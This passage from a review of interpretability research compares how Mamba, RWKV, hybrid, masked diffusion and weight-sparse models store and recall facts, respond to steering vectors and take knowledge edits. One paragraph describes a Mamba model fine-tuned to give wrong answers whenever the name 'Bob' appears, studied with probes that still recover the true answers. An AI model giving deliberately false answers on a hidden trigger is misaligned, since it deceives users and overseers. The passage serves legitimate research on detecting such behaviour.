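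The correlation measures whether two features rise and fall together, whatever their scale. Suppose a Pythia feature has activations of 0, 0, 2 and 4 on four tokens. A Mamba feature with activations of 0, 0, 1 and 2 correlates perfectly with it. One with activations of 0, 0, 4 and 2 is active on the same tokens, but its correlation with the Pythia feature is only 0.64.

The average best match between the two architectures was 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models with different random seeds and 0.81 for two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model. Most of the shortfall from a perfect match therefore comes from the autoencoders and from chance differences in training, and changing the architecture seems to add only 0.02. Individual neurons, however, showed almost no similarity between the two architectures.

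Matching features also appeared at similar relative depths. A feature in one of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its match about twice as many layers into Mamba. The researchers repeated the comparison with a 169-million-parameter version of RWKV and got similar results, though the correlations were slightly lower.

There are two reasons to discount the average. Mamba has twice as many layers, and so twice as many candidate features, which makes a good match somewhat more likely by chance. The best matches were also mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark, which any model trained on the same text would probably need. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, although that was also true between the two Pythia models.

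Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, they compare Mamba-130M with GPT-2 Small and report an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, with 5% of features transferable between the two.

The activation figures are close, so the disagreement is mainly about function. Two features can be active on the same words but affect the output differently, just as a neuron can predict a hallucination without causing it. Wang, Ge and colleagues didn't insert one model's features into the other, so their correlations can't rule this out.

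But Mohan and colleagues don't define functional similarity or explain when a feature counts as transferable, so their low figures are hard to interpret. Their two models were also trained on different data, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. Their autoencoders compress 768 dimensions into 230, whereas Wang, Ge and colleagues expand 768 into 24,576 to separate overlapping features, so "feature" means something different in each paper. The high correlation is better supported, but it is evidence that the models detect similar things in a text, not that they use them in the same way.

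### Steering recurrent models

For someone who wants to change a model's behaviour, a more direct test is whether interventions that work in Transformers also work in recurrent models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried this with steering vectors. They gave each model multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including hallucination, sycophancy and refusal, and calculated

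steering vector = average state when the answer shows the behaviour − average state when it does not

They then added multiples of this vector to the residual stream. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM 3B, a Transformer pretrained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. It had little or no effect on sycophancy or refusal in either model. Among larger models, steering affected these two behaviours less in RWKV-v5 7B than in Llama 2 7B, though more consistently across layers. All of these figures are for whichever layer gave the largest effect.

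In recurrent models, researchers can also intervene on the fixed-size state that carries information from earlier tokens. Paulo and colleagues calculated steering vectors for this state in the same way. Steering the state also worked, and steering both the state and the residual stream was usually slightly more effective than steering either alone. The combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects, perhaps because changing the residual stream already alters the state. In RWKV, a single change to the state just before the answer could make the model write a story in French instead of English.

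They also fine-tuned Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained only on easy questions without "Bob" could still pick out the correct answers to hard questions that included the name. The best probe scored 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5, and the same type of probe scored 0.75 in BTLM. So in Mamba too, a false answer doesn't show that the model has lost the information.

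These experiments show that general methods for reading and steering internal states transfer fairly well. But Paulo and colleagues did not test circuits, and adding a vector to a whole layer does not reveal which components produce a behaviour.

Mohan and colleagues tried a more targeted intervention. They looked for a bottleneck in Mamba-130M, meaning a layer that limits the model's performance. (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso use the word for a layer that a task's information has to pass through.) Using several measures, they identified layer 20 of 24. They selected the dimensions there whose activity varied most across inputs, then multiplied 435 of them by five and another 155 by two. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven state-space models and six benchmarks.

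This is weak evidence for a small, controllable component. The 590 amplified dimensions make up more than three quarters of the layer's 768. In one test, removing the whole layer raised accuracy from 63.5% to 77.0%, and setting the selected dimensions to zero raised it to 78.0%, so silencing them apparently helped, just as amplifying them did. The results on one instruction-following benchmark also seem to conflict. The paper reports a gain of 17.5% in its main comparison, but in a control experiment, steering layer 20 left accuracy at its original 72.5%. All six benchmarks measure ability, so they don't show whether the method could reduce an undesired behaviour.

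### What each part of a hybrid carries

Hybrid models contain both attention and recurrent layers. In Qwen3.5, one attention layer follows every three Gated DeltaNet layers, which are recurrent. Falcon-H1 runs attention and Mamba side by side in the same block. As a hybrid model processes a prompt, its attention layers cache information about every token, while its recurrent layers compress the prompt into a fixed-size state.

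Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, separated the roles of the attention cache and the recurrent state. They let a model read a context, deleted either the cache or the state, and then asked a question. The context contained a small dictionary, a list, an instruction to answer in a certain language, or a description of a persona such as a pirate.

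| Success (%) | Qwen3.5-4B, both | Cache only | State only | Falcon-H1-3B, both | Cache only | State only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a dictionary entry | 100 | 89 | 0 | 100 | 64 | 0 |
| Find an item in a list | 100 | 98 | 0 | 96 | 83 | 0 |
| Answer in the right language | 97 | 1 | 70 | 94 | 1 | 79 |
| Adopt the persona | 69 | 14 | 49 | 71 | 6 | 28 |

Exact recall depended on attention, while language and persona depended mainly on the recurrent state. Deleting either the attention cache or the recurrent state leaves the model with a combination it would never normally encounter, which might explain some of the failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and its own instruction about which language to use. In at least 99% of cases, both models gave the dictionary entry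 from the cache's context in the language from the state's context. This test is stronger evidence than the deletions because both the cache and the state were intact.

The cache can hold an instruction that the model then fails to follow. In 90% of cases, Qwen3.5-9B with only the cache correctly named the language it was supposed to use, but it did so in English and almost never in the language itself. The state seems to preserve the general meaning of a text without its exact words. After a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only the state usually answered, wrongly, that "sleep" had been in the list. It made this mistake for 87% of closely related words and 10% of unrelated ones.

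The division was less clear in some larger models. In Falcon-H1-34B, the state alone produced the right language 41% of the time and the cache alone 25%. The cache also preserved the persona better than the state did. When the researchers mixed two contexts, this model got both the entry and the language right in only 71% to 72% of cases. Exact recall still depended almost entirely on attention in every model they tested.

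These results concern only information in the prompt, because deleting a cache or a state removes what the model has just read and leaves its weights unchanged. They don't show whether a hybrid relies on its attention, recurrent or MLP layers to recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They also don't show where a tendency learned in training, such as sycophancy, comes from, even though a persona in the prompt acts mainly through the recurrent state.

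Jin and colleagues provide some evidence on removing stored knowledge from a hybrid, because they included a Qwen3.5 model in their tests of REX. REX greatly lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous biology, but unrelated training reversed more than half of the drop. The method mainly targets the experts, which replace an ordinary MLP layer, so the experiment provides little evidence about what the attention and recurrent layers contribute. Causal tracing could test this by restoring the output of each type of layer separately at the last subject token. Qwen3.5 has attention and recurrence in different layers, so the test would avoid the problem in Mamba, where a single block multiplies its two branches together.

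## What determines where a fact is recalled: architecture, training objective or the individual model?

Mamba and GPT-2 XL have very different architectures, but both recall facts at the last token of the subject's name. Sen Sharma and colleagues suggest that this comes from their shared training objective, next-token prediction. Recall first becomes possible and useful at the end of the name, because a model that reads from left to right can't identify the Space Needle until it reaches "Needle", and may then need facts about the tower to predict what follows. If this speculation is right, any new architecture with the same objective should recall facts in the same place.

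Mamba changes the architecture and keeps the training objective. Masked diffusion models allow the opposite test, because most are Transformers with a different objective. In these models, recall is still concentrated at the end of the name, but less strongly. Because they process text in both directions, reading order can't be the whole explanation for where recall happens.

### How masked diffusion models read and write

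To train a masked diffusion model, developers hide random parts of each text. They draw a number t between 0 and 1, replace each token with a mask with probability t, and train the model to predict all the hidden tokens at once. The loss for one text is

(1/t) × sum over masked tokens of −log P(token | visible text)

Heavily masked texts have more terms in the sum, so dividing by t stops them from dominating training. To write an answer, the model starts with a row of masks. It predicts every masked token, fills in only the prediction it gives the highest probability, and repeats this on the partly filled row.

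In GPT-2 XL, "Needle" has the same internal state whatever follows it. In a masked diffusion model, "Needle" can attend to the words after it, so from the first layer onwards its state can differ between "The Space Needle is in" and "The Space Needle was designed by". "Space" can also attend to "Needle", so the name's last token is no longer the only one with access to the whole name.

### The same site, but weaker

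In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Haewon Park and Yohan Jo traced facts in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, and compared them with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They added noise to the subject, placed eight masks after the prompt, and read the answer's probability at the first mask. All four models had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLP layers. Park and Jo found the same layers in LLaDA and Dream with two other methods, one based on gradients and one that set MLP outputs to zero.

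The early site had a smaller effect in the masked diffusion models. To check whether this was only because those models were less confident, Park and Jo grouped the facts by the probability of the correct answer in the clean run. The comparison covered 548 to 835 facts per model. The table shows three of the nine groups.

| Lost probability recovered at the early site (%) | Llama 3 8B | LLaDA 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Dream 7B |
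|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probability 0.1–0.2 | 71 | 21 | 84 | 34 |
| Clean probability 0.5–0.6 | 76 | 19 | 66 | 41 |
| Clean probability 0.9–1.0 | 86 | 49 | 93 | 67 |

The gap remained in every group. Park and Jo conclude that recall in masked diffusion models is spread over more layers and tokens.

### Could the site be inherited?

Dream's developers started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so Dream may have kept a site that next-token prediction had already created. LLaDA is the better test of the conjecture because its developers trained it from scratch, so its early site can't be left over from next-token training. But LLaDA and Llama 3 also had different training data, so the objective may not account for the whole difference in strength.

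In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied how much such a conversion changes a model. They compared Qwen2.5 with Dream, and Llama 2 with DiffuLLaMA, a masked diffusion model made from it. For each of four tasks, they selected the 1,000 edges with the largest estimated effects in each model. They measured the percentage of edges selected in either model that were selected in both, and the average layer of the selected components, weighted by effect.

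| Task | Edges shared, Qwen2.5 and Dream (%) | Average layer, Qwen2.5 → Dream | Edges shared, Llama 2 and DiffuLLaMA (%) | Average layer, Llama 2 → DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 19.3 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 8.8 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Naming a later year | 29.0 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 5.4 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 0.8 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 3.2 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling a gap in a text | 22.5 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 1.8 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

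The low overlaps are weak evidence of a new mechanism, since two circuits for the same task can share very few edges even within one model. The change in depth is more informative. The computation stayed at a similar depth or moved a few layers earlier for tasks that needed only the preceding text, but moved to the first few layers for tasks that depended on the whole text. Kong and colleagues did not test factual recall, but completing "The Space Needle is in" requires only the preceding text, so Dream could well have kept much of Qwen2.5's mechanism.

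The early site is also stronger in Dream than in LLaDA when each is compared with its paired model. This would make sense if Dream had inherited part of the site, but one model of each kind is too few to tell. Park and Jo tested three more masked diffusion models. In the smallest, DiffuGPT-m, which its developers converted from GPT-2 Medium, tracing peaked at the first token of the subject instead of the last.

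### A different key for the same lookup

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied the subject's tokens in LLaDA by hiding them with masks, which are common in the model's training inputs, instead of adding noise. Restoring the output of the first attention layer at those tokens recovered 24% of the lost probability, restoring the next eight MLP layers recovered 78%, and restoring both recovered 94%.

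They propose that the first attention layer adds the wording of the relation to the subject's tokens, and that the MLP layers use the combination to look up the fact. The three percentages don't establish this, because 24% and 78% add up to more than 94%, so the two parts could be contributing independently. A more specific test limited what the subject's tokens could attend to in the first layer. When those tokens could attend only to the relation, the layer kept 84% of its effect, compared with 21% when they could attend only to the subject.

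The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Guo and colleagues used the model's internal states for the subject to search a collection of written facts. When they subtracted what the relation's words had added in the first layer, the search still found the right subject every time, but it picked the right one of that subject's four facts no more often than chance. When they substituted another relation's contribution, the results shifted towards that relation. This shows that the states contain the relation, though searching a collection isn't the same as recalling a fact from the weights.

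If the relation comes after the subject, an autoregressive model can't combine the two at the subject token, so it has to select the fact later. Both kinds of model therefore use the same token and mostly the same type of layer, but their MLP layers receive different keys.

When Guo and colleagues hid the subject and left the object visible, as in a sentence that gives "Seattle" but omits the tower's name, the early site also moved, this time to the object's tokens. Recall seems to happen at whichever entity is visible in the input, which in an ordinary left-to-right prompt is the subject. This explanation is broader than the conjecture and covers both training objectives, but it doesn't explain why the last token of a name matters more than the first when both can attend to the whole name.

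The experiment may help explain why LLaDA's site looked weak in the earlier traces. Park and Jo restored one token at a time, while Guo and colleagues restored all of the subject's tokens and recovered nearly everything. If each token can draw on the whole name, the information needed for recall may be spread across them. The two teams also corrupted the subject differently, so comparing their results can't settle whether this explanation is right.

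### Why edits fail on longer answers

Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models by placing one mask after the prompt for each token of the new answer. Edits worked best at the last subject token in early to middle layers. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers.

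With 500 CounterFact edits, the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream gave the new answer 91% and 97% of the time, compared with 99% for Llama 3 and 100% for Qwen2.5. But nearly all of CounterFact's answers are a single token. On a dataset with longer answers, edits to the masked diffusion models often failed.

| Edits that produced the new answer (%) | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
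|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98 | 95 | 92 | 89 |
| LLaDA 8B | 92 | 60 | 33 | 27 |
| LLaDA 8B, corrected method | – | 87 | 76 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| Dream 7B | 97 | 88 | 47 | 34 |
| Dream 7B, corrected method | – | 99 | 90 | 80 |

The cause is that MEMIT searches for a value that makes the model predict the whole answer when every token of it is masked. Once the model fills in one token, its input is one that the search never included. To test this, Park and Jo took edits to LLaDA that gave the right prediction for every masked token, then filled in the first token correctly. In 33% to 53% of cases, at least one of the remaining predictions became wrong. When the new answer was "trance", made up of the tokens "tr" and "ance", the model sometimes wrote "dance" or "trit".

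The corrected method reveals a random selection of the answer's tokens at each step of the search, so that the value also works for partly filled answers. It also runs the search for longer. For four-token answers in LLaDA, the longer search alone raised success from 27% to 39%, and adding partly filled answers raised it to 73%. The correction also raised AlphaEdit's success on the same answers from 34% to 91%.

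Edits also have to work when the question is reworded. If the key includes the relation's wording, an edit fitted to one sentence should work poorly on others. Guo and colleagues therefore fitted each edit to many versions of a sentence with some of the relation's words masked. Success on reworded prompts rose from 54% to 68% in LLaDA and from 72% to 99% in Dream.

Questions that give the object and ask for the subject were harder. After an edit made from the subject's side, LLaDA answered 22.5% of these questions with the intended subject, compared with 22.4% before any edit. Adding a second edit from the object's side raised this to 42%, and using many masked versions of both edits raised it to 63%. So even a model that can read a fact in either direction may need a separate edit for each direction, and the same might be true for removing a fact.

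### Differences between models with the same objective

Transformers trained on next-token prediction also differ in where they recall facts. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Minyeong Choe and colleagues traced 100 CounterFact facts in each of 17 models. At the last subject token, restoring early MLP layers had the largest effect in most GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention layers did. Both types of layer contributed across the Qwen family, which they tested at 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

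They then restored the subject's state but kept the corrupted values in the layers that had seemed most important. The table shows how much this reduced the restoration's effect.

| Reduction in effect (%) | Attention held at corrupted values | MLP held at corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

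By this test, the MLP layers mattered most in every model, including Qwen. Choe and colleagues suspect the test underestimates attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. In a further test, they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero. When they did this to early attention layers in Qwen, far fewer of the model's top predictions were words related to the subject. However, that measure can't show whether the model lost the particular fact.

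Park and Jo found that the MLP layers had the largest effect in Qwen2.5 7B, followed by early attention. They used a larger model than Choe and colleagues, in its chat version, and tested several hundred facts from a different dataset. They also measured the share of lost probability recovered for each fact, whereas Choe and colleagues averaged the raw increase in probability, which gives more weight to facts the model predicts with high probability. Both teams added the same relative amount of noise, so the type of corruption probably doesn't explain the difference. Both found that early attention contributes in Qwen, and their results differ mainly in how it ranks.

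Early attention might help build the input that later MLP layers use to recall a fact, without storing the fact itself. For instance, it could collect the parts of a name so that the MLP layers can recognise it. Restoring the attention output would then recover the answer only because later MLP layers received the right input. This would fit the results in the table and resembles the process that Guo and colleagues propose for LLaDA, but nobody has tested it directly in Qwen.

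It is also unclear why the families differ. Choe and colleagues compared the width of the MLP layers, the number and type of attention heads, and vocabulary size, but none of these consistently predicted which type of layer had the larger effect. The difference also remained when they tested only subjects that were a single token long. Models that DeepSeek made by training existing Qwen and Llama models to imitate its own R1 model provide a better clue. The Qwen-based ones generally resembled Qwen, and the Llama-based one resembled Llama, so this later training did not replace the original model's pattern.

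Some models differ from the rest of their family. Early attention also had a large effect in GPT-2 Large. In Llama 3.2 3B, restoring attention had no clear effect, but setting early attention to zero did considerable damage. An engineer therefore can't choose which layers to edit from the model family alone.

### Training a model to have small circuits

Developers can also influence how compact a circuit is. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

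They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node fixed at its average value. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the circuits in ordinary Transformers that predicted code equally well. Each edge is a single non-zero weight, so these circuits are far more detailed than a graph of whole heads and MLP layers. The circuit for closing a string needed only nine edges, linking two MLP neurons and one attention head.

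Removing the nodes of one of these circuits, while leaving the rest of the model intact, severely reduced performance on that circuit's task. The indirect object circuit had failed this test. Researchers also used one of the new circuits to predict an error. The circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal. Long lists did cause errors, both in this model and in similarly capable ordinary models.

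Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, had a language model write a short rule for when each individual weight matters, then tested the rule on new text. The rules held up for 15% and 10% of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. The paper also cites an argument by Drori, who trained one of the sparse models, that circuits in such models may be interpretable yet unfaithful to how the model works.

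Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They tested only rules of Python, not stored facts. A rule about quotation marks applies to every string, whereas each athlete's sport has to be memorised separately, so sparse training might not make factual recall as compact as the Python rules.

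### What researchers have tested

The evidence on architecture is better controlled than that on training objective, because Mamba and Pythia were trained on the same data, while LLaDA and Llama 3 were trained on different data. Several combinations of architecture and training objective remain untested.

| Architecture | Objective | Where recall begins | Components involved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
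| Transformer (GPT, Llama) | Next token | Last subject token | Mostly MLP layers | Meng and colleagues; Choe and colleagues |
| Transformer (Qwen2.5) | Next token | Last subject token | MLP layers and early attention | Choe and colleagues; Park and Jo |
| Transformer (LLaDA, Dream) | Masked diffusion | Last subject token, less concentrated; the object if the subject is hidden | Early attention, then MLP layers | Park and Jo; Guo and colleagues |
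| Weight-sparse Transformer | Next token | Untested | Untested for facts | – |
| Mamba | Next token | Last subject token | Whole block, with no specialised part | Sen Sharma and colleagues |
| RWKV | Next token | Just before the end of the name, in one fact | Untested | *RWKV* |
| Hybrid | Next token | Untested | Untested | – |
| Recurrent or hybrid | Masked diffusion | Untested | Untested | – |
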